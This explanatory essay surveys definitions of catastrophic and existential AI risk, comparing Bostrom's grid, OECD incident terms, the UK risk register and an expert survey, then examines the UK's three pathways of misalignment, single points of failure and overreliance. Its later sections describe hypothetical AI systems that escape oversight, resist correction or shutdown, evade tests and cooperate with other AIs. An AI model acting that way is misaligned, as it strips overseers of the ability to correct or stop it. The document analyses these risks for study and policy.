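# How catastrophic and existential AI risk are defined, and how misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance could harm a whole society

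## What do "catastrophic" and "existential" mean when said of AI?

A catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems, or people using them, will cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war, from which the world might still recover. An existential risk from AI is the risk that they will cause human extinction or leave humanity with a permanently and drastically worse future than it could otherwise have had. Philosophers and risk researchers developed both terms in the 2000s to describe dangers ranging from asteroids to engineered viruses, including AI. Governments, legislators and AI companies have since adopted the terms, but they do not agree on how much harm makes a catastrophe. This matters because a law or company policy that covers only "catastrophic" risk does not apply to harms smaller than its drafters had in mind.

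### The parts of a risk

Risk analysts distinguish several things that people lump together in everyday speech. On an icy doorstep, the ice is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Someone slipping is the event, and a broken wrist is the consequence. Likelihood is the chance that someone slips this winter, and severity is how bad the injury is. Salting the step lowers the likelihood, while putting a rubber mat at the bottom lowers only the severity.

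*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the same words to AI. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts the capability itself as the hazard because it has two uses. The biological knowledge that helps a medical researcher does harm only when someone uses it to make a weapon.

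The harm from an icy step also depends on who uses it. A fall that bruises a teenager may break an eighty-year-old's hip (vulnerability), and an icy step at a railway station endangers more people than one at a cottage (exposure). For this reason, *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a book chapter on existential risk, argues that an emphasis on hazards is too narrow. Catastrophes may arise from weaknesses in a society and from interactions among social, cultural and natural processes, many of which would not look like a global threat on their own. The point has some weight for AI, because the harm to a hospital or payment network when a model fails depends on how the organization has arranged its work as well as on the model.

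The usual way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of 10 million deaths comes to 100,000 expected deaths. Baum (2009), reviewing the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* for the journal *Risk Analysis*, gives this as the general definition of risk, but says that global catastrophic risks are those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability. "Catastrophic" and "existential" therefore describe only how severe a danger is, and someone who thinks AI-caused extinction wildly improbable can still consistently call it an existential risk.

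### Bostrom's grid

The present sense of "existential risk" goes back to an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people are in danger), its intensity (how badly each of them would suffer) and its probability. He set scope against intensity in a grid of six cells, with an example in each:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
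|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable harm is one that its victims can recover from or find ways to live with. A terminal harm either annihilates them or permanently prevents them from living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person include a lifetime prison sentence, so the term does not only cover death. He applies the same idea at the global scale to define an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

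Under this definition, whether a catastrophe is existential depends largely on how long it lasts. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would count as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it, though it would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. Bostrom insists that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. If the same regime could never end, it would be an existential catastrophe.

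Bostrom's essay already included AI. It listed sudden ways in which intelligent life might go extinct, in a rough order of probability that he called tentative. "Badly programmed superintelligence", meaning a flawed system far more intelligent than humans, came fourth, after the malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. In his example, people tell such a system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The system does what it was told to do, so the fault lies in the goal it was given.

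Nobody can estimate the probability of such an outcome by counting past cases. Bostrom therefore treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief given the available evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because what matters for a decision is what people could know at the time. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he compares this to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Entering is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether the cave is empty, even if it is. By this argument, concern about AI can be reasonable without a track record of disasters. But a claim of existential risk from AI is then a judgement made with incomplete knowledge, and another informed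 person may judge quite differently.

Bostrom revised the grid twice. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, added a column for imperceptible harms and a row for trans-generational ones, which reach people not yet born. By 2013 Bostrom had renamed "intensity" as "severity" and "terminal" as "crushing", and added a "pan-generational" row for harms that reach all or almost all future generations, not just several. An existential risk now had to be both crushing and pan-generational. On the 2013 grid, "ephemeral global tyranny" falls outside the existential corner.

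*A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the scope axis mixes space and time. "Personal", "local" and "global" measure how far a harm spreads, while "trans-generational" measures how long it lasts. The objection is sound. A genocide that wipes out one people is local in space but permanent in time, so it has no natural place on an axis that runs from one person to all generations. The objection doesn't affect the existential corner, where harm is at its maximum in both space and time.

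### How large is a global catastrophe?

In their 2008 book, Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that "global catastrophic risk" lacks a sharp definition, and used it loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They excluded events that cause 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, but included those that cause 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately left the thousandfold gap between these thresholds vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off "at this stage".

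Readers have tended to want a cutoff anyway. A year later, Baum reported the definition as events causing roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more. The original gave these upper figures as an example of a disaster that clearly qualifies, but Baum's summary made them the minimum. A disaster with two million deaths, which the original wording leaves undecided, is therefore not a global catastrophe under his summary.

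Even catastrophes that kill more than 10 million people have happened many times. The editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. People survived these events and could study them. Humanity has never had an existential catastrophe, and nobody could learn from one and do better next time, which is why the editors hold that the approach to existential risks must be proactive.

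### Extinction, existential, catastrophic

The editors class human extinction as one kind of existential catastrophe, and existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. So a global catastrophic risk need not be existential, and an existential risk need not involve extinction.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes in 2013, shows why someone might draw a firm line between existential and merely catastrophic harm. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and extinction would prevent all the human history that could happen in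 that time. With today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent would leave some 80 million people alive. It would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would be existential only if the survivors and their descendants could never rebuild.

Bostrom estimates how many future lives an existential catastrophe could prevent. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, the total is 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. This conclusion depends on assuming that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and that a life someone might or might not bring into existence counts as much as one already under way. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than other global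 catastrophes depends very sensitively on controversial questions of this kind. A reader who rejects the assumptions can still accept the definition of existential risk without accepting that reducing it has overwhelming priority.

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). He sorts these catastrophes by the kind of bad future that becomes permanent: extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form, with little or no value. A government that used AI surveillance to make its own overthrow impossible, everywhere and for good, would belong to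 the last group even if it took power without bloodshed. Although the definition refers to humanity, Ord leaves room for the value of other animals, the environment and any successors to *Homo sapiens*.

This definition depends on what "potential" means, and writers interpret it differently. In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He measured the last three against "technological maturity", roughly the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could feasibly reach. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. One form of this is a plateau, so a world that settled for good at a comfortable level of technology could count as an existential catastrophe, which many people who fear extinction would find odd. Bostrom even suggests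 that permanently losing the possibility of transforming human biology might be one. Ord's category of dystopia, a world with little or no value, requires less agreement about what humanity should achieve.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that people increasingly use the concept when discussing new technologies, although its meaning is not completely clear. One choice she examines is whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Suppose a war leaves a few thousand survivors with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever rebuilding. The best future open to them is as good as it was before, so in one sense their potential is intact, but the expected value of their future has almost vanished. She also examines whether to judge by prospects at the time (ex ante) or by how things turn out (ex post). If the survivors did rebuild,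 the war would not count as an existential catastrophe under an ex post definition. The same difficulty would arise if people lost control of their AI systems but kept a small chance of regaining it.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, also objects on moral grounds to where Bostrom draws the boundary. It says he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so consigns planet-wide historical violence to a lesser category. The objection is understandable, because his 2002 essay calls the worst disasters of the past, world wars included, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. But the chapter reads his definition too narrowly when it takes existential risks to be those that lead to extinction, since his wording has always covered permanent ruin with survivors. The remaining concern is that if funders and governments direct their attention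 and money only to existential risks, a disaster that kills 50 million people and then ends may get less preparation than it deserves.

### The words enter the AI debate

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories asked the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement is one sentence long because the researcher David Krueger had proposed that a single sentence would draw a broader consensus than a longer letter. The risk had previously been discussed mostly in philosophy papers and at specialist institutes, but Rishi Sunak, then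 the British prime minister, responded to the statement by saying that his government was looking at it very carefully.

The sentence names extinction, the narrowest of the nested terms, and does not use "existential" or "catastrophic". The word "other" places extinction in a wider class of societal-scale risks, which the sentence does not define. Its two comparisons, pandemics and nuclear war, differ in severity. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe but nowhere near an existential one. Bostrom had written in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential either, but that an all-out war between the superpowers might have been. The signatories gave no probability and no mechanism. That brevity probably helped to collect signatures, but it left unclear whether they had in mind events such as an AI failure that killed five million people or one that stopped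 a country's banks for a month.

Critics objected to the emphasis on extinction. Some, including people at Human Rights Watch, argued that scientists should work on the known harms of AI instead of speculative future ones. The researcher Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of those issuing the warnings had put billions of dollars into the companies building the systems. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were also important and urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

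Two surveys of AI risk, both dated 23 September 2025, still define "catastrophic" differently. Chin applies the word to harm that is both large and widespread, such as the deaths of several million people or a grave worldwide breakdown of political and social order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, apply it to geographically widespread harm that affects at least about 10 per cent of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. The two figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because Chin counts deaths while Grey and Segerie count people affected.

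Some of Grey and Segerie's own examples fit poorly with their figure of 10 per cent of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's people, so it reaches 10 per cent only if those who fell ill and recovered also count. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, another of their examples, would reach it only in China or India, counting only that nation's inhabitants. The figure seems to be a rough indication of scale, as the 10 million deaths were in 2008, and a law that used it as a threshold would exclude several of the disasters the pair wanted to include.

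The surveys also differ over how the two terms relate. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, while Grey and Segerie treat the two as separate categories, describing catastrophic risks as those that allow eventual recovery. Existential risk is a subset only if "catastrophic" also covers harm such as the loss of political freedom or the breakdown of social order, as it does for Chin and for the 2008 editors. If catastrophe were measured in deaths alone, a bloodless and permanent tyranny would be existential by Ord's definition but not catastrophic.

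### Systemic risk and three causes of harm

The term "systemic risk" often appears beside these words. It comes from finance, where it means the risk that one failure spreads through a connected system and damages the whole. When a bank fails, for example, the banks that lent to it lose money, some of them fail in turn, and frightened depositors withdraw their savings from banks that were sound. Grey and Segerie use the term more broadly, for harms that no single actor intends and that emerge as AI becomes part of complex social systems, including mass unemployment, concentration of power and cascading failures across infrastructure. Of these, cascading failure is closest to the financial meaning. The EU's AI Act uses the term as a legal category for large-scale risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

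Severity describes how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause. Chin summarises a 2023 report by the UK Government Office for Science as outlining three broad pathways to catastrophic or existential harm from AI: misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down the larger system. Overreliance is depending on an AI system more than its reliability warrants, or so much that people could not manage without it. Any of the three can produce harm of any size. A shopping assistant that orders the wrong shoes and a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device are both misaligned, but the harms they cause belong in opposite corners of Bostrom's grid.

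## What separates society-wide harm from ordinary harm?

Ordinary harm stays with identifiable people or organisations, and existing courts, insurers, regulators and emergency services can absorb it. When software misses a tumour on a scan, for example, the patient may die, but the family can sue, the hospital's insurer can pay, and a regulator can take the software off the market. Society-wide harm disrupts functions a whole society relies on, or exceeds that society's capacity to cope, and reaches people who had no part in using the system. If an AI failure stopped card payments across a country for a week, someone who had never used an AI system would still struggle to buy food.

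Most recorded AI harm is closer to ordinary harm, such as a missed tumour, than to society-wide harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, holds more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Grey and Segerie cite it for what they call individual and local risks, such as self-driving car crashes and biased hiring decisions.

### From incident to disaster

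The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has a ladder of terms for this. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drafted it after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. On the lowest step is an AI incident, an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm of at least one of four kinds:

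- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serious AI incident involves more severe forms of the harms found in an ordinary incident. A single death qualifies, as does a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster, the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". This wording draws on definitions from the United Nations' disaster office and the Red Cross.

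A disaster can be local. If a faulty AI controller contaminated a small town's water and the town had to borrow tankers and doctors from its neighbours, that would be a disaster, even if a large city could have handled the same number of patients unaided. Whether harm reaches the top step therefore depends on who suffers it as well as how much there is.

The scale has some weak points. "May test" is a low bar, because a bad storm tests even a town that copes well. The middle level is also broad, running from one death to any number that a society can manage. And every disaster must first be a serious incident, but disruption of infrastructure counts as one only if it is irreversible. A five-day national blackout that killed nobody would therefore have to qualify as serious harm to property or communities instead. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious, so a government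 could fix this.

### The UK's scale of national harm

Emergency planners need a finer scale that they can apply before anything has happened. The UK Government publishes a register of the most serious risks facing the country, based on a classified assessment. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then rate its impact as minor, limited, moderate, significant or catastrophic.

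The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) sets out how officials reach the rating. They score seven kinds of impact from 0 to 5, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and combine the results. The seven are human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the middle step, "moderate", means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. A cyberattack that disrupts water for a large population and takes several months to recover from is rated moderate.

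"Catastrophic" on this scale means catastrophic for the UK. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government applies the word to a pandemic, a national power cut and the loss of drinking water. Officials raised the water risk to the top score after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than they had expected. A risk can be rated catastrophic with far fewer deaths than Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million.

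The British scale separates harms that the OECD's middle step groups together, and its seven scores capture damage that a death count would miss. The OECD's top step accounts for how well a particular community can respond, which fixed figures cannot do. But the British register covers only acute risks, which are distinct events that require an emergency response. The government uses a separate method to assess chronic risks, which weaken a country over years. The guide's examples of chronic risks include climate change and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

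### Seven candidate criteria

**Magnitude.** Any sensible test of magnitude would include an AI-designed virus that killed two million people and exclude a self-driving car that killed one pedestrian. For cases in between, a total means little without the period and area it covers. For example, 5,000 deaths could occur in one city in an afternoon or across the whole world over five years.

One criterion is the **share of the population** affected. The UK's planners assume that a future pandemic could make up to half the population ill, whereas a hiring system that wrongly rejects 500 applicants affects a tiny share. Using a share also shows how severe a harm is for a small place, since 400 deaths would be about one person in 170,000 in the UK but one in five in a town of 2,000. The share depends on what counts as being affected, because a music app may reach half a country every day and do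 little harm.

Harm from AI can reach people who never used the system, but that alone does not make it society-wide. Someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's bad medical advice is a user, and users can at least read reviews, sign a contract or stop using the product. Someone who catches a virus that a stranger designed with a chatbot's help could not have avoided the harm by staying away from AI. A pedestrian killed by a self-driving car was not a user either, yet this is an ordinary kind of harm, and courts have dealt with road deaths for a century.

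One criterion is the **loss of essential functions**. If an image generator goes offline for a week, millions of people may be annoyed, but they can still eat, travel and call an ambulance. In a national power cut, water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications soon fail too. The British method lists ten essential services: transport, healthcare, education, financial services, food, water, energy, emergency services, telecommunications and government services. This criterion captures harm that a count of deaths leaves out. If a country's ambulance line fails for a day, everyone loses protection, including the great majority who did not need an ambulance.

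Society-wide harm differs from ordinary harm partly in how fast it spreads compared with how fast people can respond. When the whole grid fails, consumers without generators lose power at once and without warning, so nobody can prepare after it starts. If AI took over a trade over twenty years, a government could see it happening and pay for retraining. The foreword to *When digital systems fail*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, warns that digital disruptions can spread at a speed and scale that existing governance frameworks are not yet designed to manage. A slow response can have the same effect as fast harm. The British guide notes that the standard response to a water outage may become overwhelmed if the outage lasts for weeks or months, or affects hundreds of thousands of customers.

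Harm meets the **reversibility** criterion if it cannot be undone. A faulty AI system would cause such harm if it destroyed a country's land records and every backup, so that many people could never again prove what they owned. A three-day payments failure would not meet the criterion if the banks then restored every account, even though it would affect the whole society. One patient's death would meet it, even though that is an ordinary harm. The criterion misclassifies both of these cases unless it refers to the society's functions rather than each victim's loss.

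**Intangible harm.** Using AI to end free elections would meet this criterion even if nobody died. The harm from a fake video that ruins one candidate's reputation is also intangible, but the candidate can go to court. Perset and Aranda count harm to democratic processes as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. The UK's 2026 register has a new entry on threats to democracy. Intangible harm is hard to measure because there is no agreed way to express the loss of free elections in deaths or dollars.

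### A thousand separate deaths

If a product with a billion users killed one user in a million each year, it would cause 1,000 deaths a year, or nearly three a day. The deaths would happen in different places for unrelated reasons, and no single day would look like a disaster.

| Criterion | Does the product meet it? |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | No, if the bar is a million deaths, which would take 1,000 years |
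| Share of the population | An eighth of humanity uses the product, but it kills one person in 8 million |
| Spread to non-users | No: everyone who dies is a user |
| Loss of essential functions | No |
| Speed against response time | Only while nobody notices the pattern |
| Reversibility | Each death is permanent, but withdrawing the product ends the harm |
| Intangible harm | No |

On the OECD's scale, each of these deaths is a serious incident, and together they may count as another, because the definition includes a "series of events". They are not a disaster, since no community stops functioning. The harm is therefore ordinary. That word sounds callous for 1,000 deaths, but here it describes only who can deal with them. Noticing the deaths may be the hardest part, because a country with ten million users would see about ten a year, scattered among its hospitals, and a doctor who saw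 one might never see another.

Once someone has noticed the deaths, the harm is manageable because the yearly number is steady. If the deaths are independent of each other, the number will typically differ from 1,000 by only about 32, the square root of 1,000, so nearly every year will have between 900 and 1,100 deaths. If courts award $5 million for each death, the total is about $5 billion a year, or $5 per user, which an insurer can add to the price.

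A second product might be perfectly safe in most years but have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million users at once. The average is again 1,000 deaths a year, but the typical deviation from that average is now about 32,000 deaths, a thousand times greater than in the first case. The bill in the bad year is $5 trillion, which no insurer could pay, and hospitals could not cope either. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but in the second the deaths come all at once. Engineers call it correlated failure when many copies of a system fail at once for the same reason.

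The comparison also shows the limits of treating separate deaths as ordinary. If the first product killed one user in a thousand, it would cause a million deaths a year, still one at a time. Antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs used against them, already causes deaths in a similar way. The UK Government's 2023 account of its method puts the toll at almost 1.3 million deaths a year worldwide, 7,600 of them in the UK. The UK figure is 38 times the 200 deaths at the top of the "moderate" step, but antimicrobial resistance has no score in the register because the government classes it as chronic. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that leaving chronic risks out makes the document more usable for the people who plan for emergencies. This is sensible for emergency planning, but anyone who treats the register as a full list of national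 dangers will miss a cause of thousands of deaths. Laws that count only deaths from a "single incident" also leave out deaths that happen separately.

### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked AI experts how likely harm of various sizes was. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 panel members, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held from September to November 2025. The team divided AI risk into 24 domains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and overreliance. Experts rated severity only in the domains they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

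For each domain, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The levels covered ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Substantial harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible civilisation-scale loss such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

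Under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent and the centralisation of power at 18 per cent. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, five domains stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when the whole panel chose the risks that worried them most.

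"Catastrophic" covers harms of very different severity here. The definition pairs a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, while Bostrom and Cirkovic paired 10 million deaths with $10 trillion in 2008, or $1 million per death. Relative to deaths, the financial threshold is therefore a tenth of what it was in 2008. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output, and since the experts rated harm over five years, many separate frauds could presumably add up to it. Some of the 18 domains may have passed 10 per cent because experts had financial losses in mind rather than mass death.

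The team acknowledges other faults in the scale. After a pilot test, it raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. It did not raise the upper limit of the severe level to match, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The team also concedes that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The severe level is also extremely wide, covering both a ferry sinking that kills 300 people and a war that kills 900,000.

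The percentages are the panel's beliefs, not observed frequencies. An average can also hide disagreement, since nine experts who say 2 per cent and one who says 82 per cent average 10 per cent. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes. The percentages for different domains can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap, one event could count under several of them, and Saeri and colleagues never asked for a joint figure. Eighteen risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe only if they were independent.

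The way the experts were chosen may have raised the estimates. Some volunteered, which people worried about AI are more likely to do, and each rated the risks they had chosen to study. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the figures are not directly comparable because one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. That conclusion applies to AI only if the panel's average is close to the true probability, which nobody has shown. The study is better evidence that informed people take large-scale harm from many kinds of AI risk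 seriously, and of which kinds worry them more.

The panel also rated users and "affected stakeholders", people affected by AI decisions who may not use the system themselves, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It gave affected stakeholders only minimal to moderate responsibility for preventing those risks. This supports treating spread to non-users as a separate criterion, since these people bear harm they can do little to prevent.

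### Which criteria add something to size?

Harm is society-wide in the OECD's sense when it exceeds a community's capacity to cope. If 1,000 deaths all occur in one city in one day, they meet this test because ambulances and hospitals run out. Speed matters here only because the deaths happen faster than services can respond, so it does not need a separate test. Neither does the share of the population killed. A town of 2,000 copes worse with 400 deaths than a country does because it has fewer doctors for each victim, and a test of capacity already accounts for that.

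If the 1,000 people die because a country's emergency phone lines failed, the death toll is the same but the harm is society-wide, since everyone in the country lost a service they relied on. Loss of essential functions is therefore a separate criterion from the number of deaths. It also covers most intangible harm, since elections and courts are essential functions. Intangible harm still needs to be named, because officials who count only deaths and money will overlook it.

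Whether the victims are users or bystanders also matters, but less. Harm must spread to non-users to be society-wide, but that spread is not sufficient. If self-driving cars killed a thousand pedestrians around the world in a year, courts and regulators would deal with it, as they do with road deaths now. Reversibility, like spread to non-users, is independent of the size of the harm. It separates society-wide harms that people recover from, such as a week without payments, from those they do not. At the extreme, it separates a catastrophe from an existential catastrophe.

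Magnitude alone is a poor guide in the middle of the range, where 1,000 deaths can be ordinary or society-wide harm, but it is harder to dismiss at the top. A product that killed a million of its users every year, one by one, might leave every hospital and bank working and harm no bystander, yet few people would call that ordinary. Whether such harm is society-wide depends partly on what "coping" means. A society copes with antimicrobial resistance if coping means keeping its services running, but not if it means being able to end the harm. The OECD's definition fits either reading.

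## Why are misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance named as the drivers?

The three drivers come from *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the UK Government Office for Science wrote for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Between April and September that year, its officials read the research and consulted more than 50 experts. They thank, among others, Geoffrey Hinton, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh. The government marked the paper "not a statement of government policy", and the experts did not necessarily agree with it.

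The discussion of existential risk takes up eleven paragraphs near the end of the main text. The officials write that people have proposed "several broad pathways" to catastrophic or existential harm, and that these include:

- Misalignment: a system improves itself and acts in the physical world without human oversight. It pursues its goals "in a way that harms human interests", and people cannot correct it or switch it off.
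- Single point of failure: intense competition gives one company a technical edge. The company exploits this until its model controls several key systems, or underlies the other models that control them. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways, through "lack of safety, controllability, and misuse".
- Overreliance: as AI improves, people give it more control over critical systems. They end up "irreversibly dependent on systems they don't fully understand", and cannot contain the failures.

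The word "include" allows for other drivers. In all three pathways, people lose the ability to put things right, because the system resists correction, nobody can control the dominant model, or society cannot manage without the failing systems.

The officials took the pathways from earlier work. The footnote numbers in their text run one ahead of the reference list, but the officials seem to have meant *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), and *Paths to failure*, a LessWrong forum post by O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues. The forum post is the closest match, covering people's growing dependence on technology they understand less and less, one organisation's decisive advantage over its rivals, and autonomous AI systems that seek power. O'Connell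 and colleagues called their map of these paths preliminary and very likely incomplete. Neither they nor the officials compared the three pathways with others to see which were more likely or worse.

### Conditions and verdict

According to the UK government paper, AI systems could threaten humanity's existence only if they outpaced the measures meant to contain them, gained control over critical systems such as weapons or financial systems, and could prevent people from switching them off. The officials accept that people might hand over this control willingly. The harm could also be indirect, for instance if an AI system's actions provoked a war.

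The condition about switching off fits misalignment best. In the overreliance pathway, the off switch may still work. But if an AI system runs a country's water supply and no person knows how to run it, people leave the system on because switching it off would stop the water.

The officials also list five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely: autonomy, evading shutdown, cooperating with other capable AI systems, situational awareness (such as recognising a test), and self-improvement. All five are properties of AI systems, so testing for them would not show that one company's model runs half a country's infrastructure, or that a hospital has no manual backup. Two of the three pathways depend on facts like these.

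The officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat. They also reported that many experts consider the risk very unlikely and see few plausible routes to it. Both statements are weaker than they sound, because failing to rule out a danger is not evidence for it, and the officials do not say how many experts were doubtful. The summary uses the phrase "highly unlikely", which means a 10 to 20 per cent chance on the probability scale printed in the same paper. The officials may not have meant it so exactly, since the main text uses "very low likelihood", which is not on the scale.

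The verdict also depends on what "existential" means. The officials use it for human extinction or societal collapse, even if the collapse is temporary, whereas Bostrom and Ord require it to be permanent. A collapse from which people recovered after a century would therefore be existential for the officials but only catastrophic for the philosophers. The paper also describes the technology as it was in October 2023, when AutoGPT, a well-known autonomous agent, frequently got stuck in a loop, so the experts' doubts are not a judgement on the systems of 2026.

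### Other ways to divide the risks

Several other groups have sorted large-scale AI risks, each for a different purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts risks by who is accountable for them. Chin also summarises the three categories in the January 2025 International AI Safety Report.

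| Source | Categories | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Misalignment, single point of failure, overreliance | How people lose the ability to correct a failure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Whether the cause is intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Who, if anyone, intends harm |
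| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility, "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation, state weaponisation | Who is accountable, and what they expected or intended |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Whether harm comes from bad actors, faulty systems or wider effects on society |

The British classification is the only one with a category called single point of failure and the only one without a category for deliberate harm. Overreliance appears elsewhere as part of a broader category. Hendrycks and colleagues place dependence on AI under the AI race because they expect competition to push companies into automating work and handing over control. The British officials also mention competition, but as the start of the single-point-of-failure pathway.

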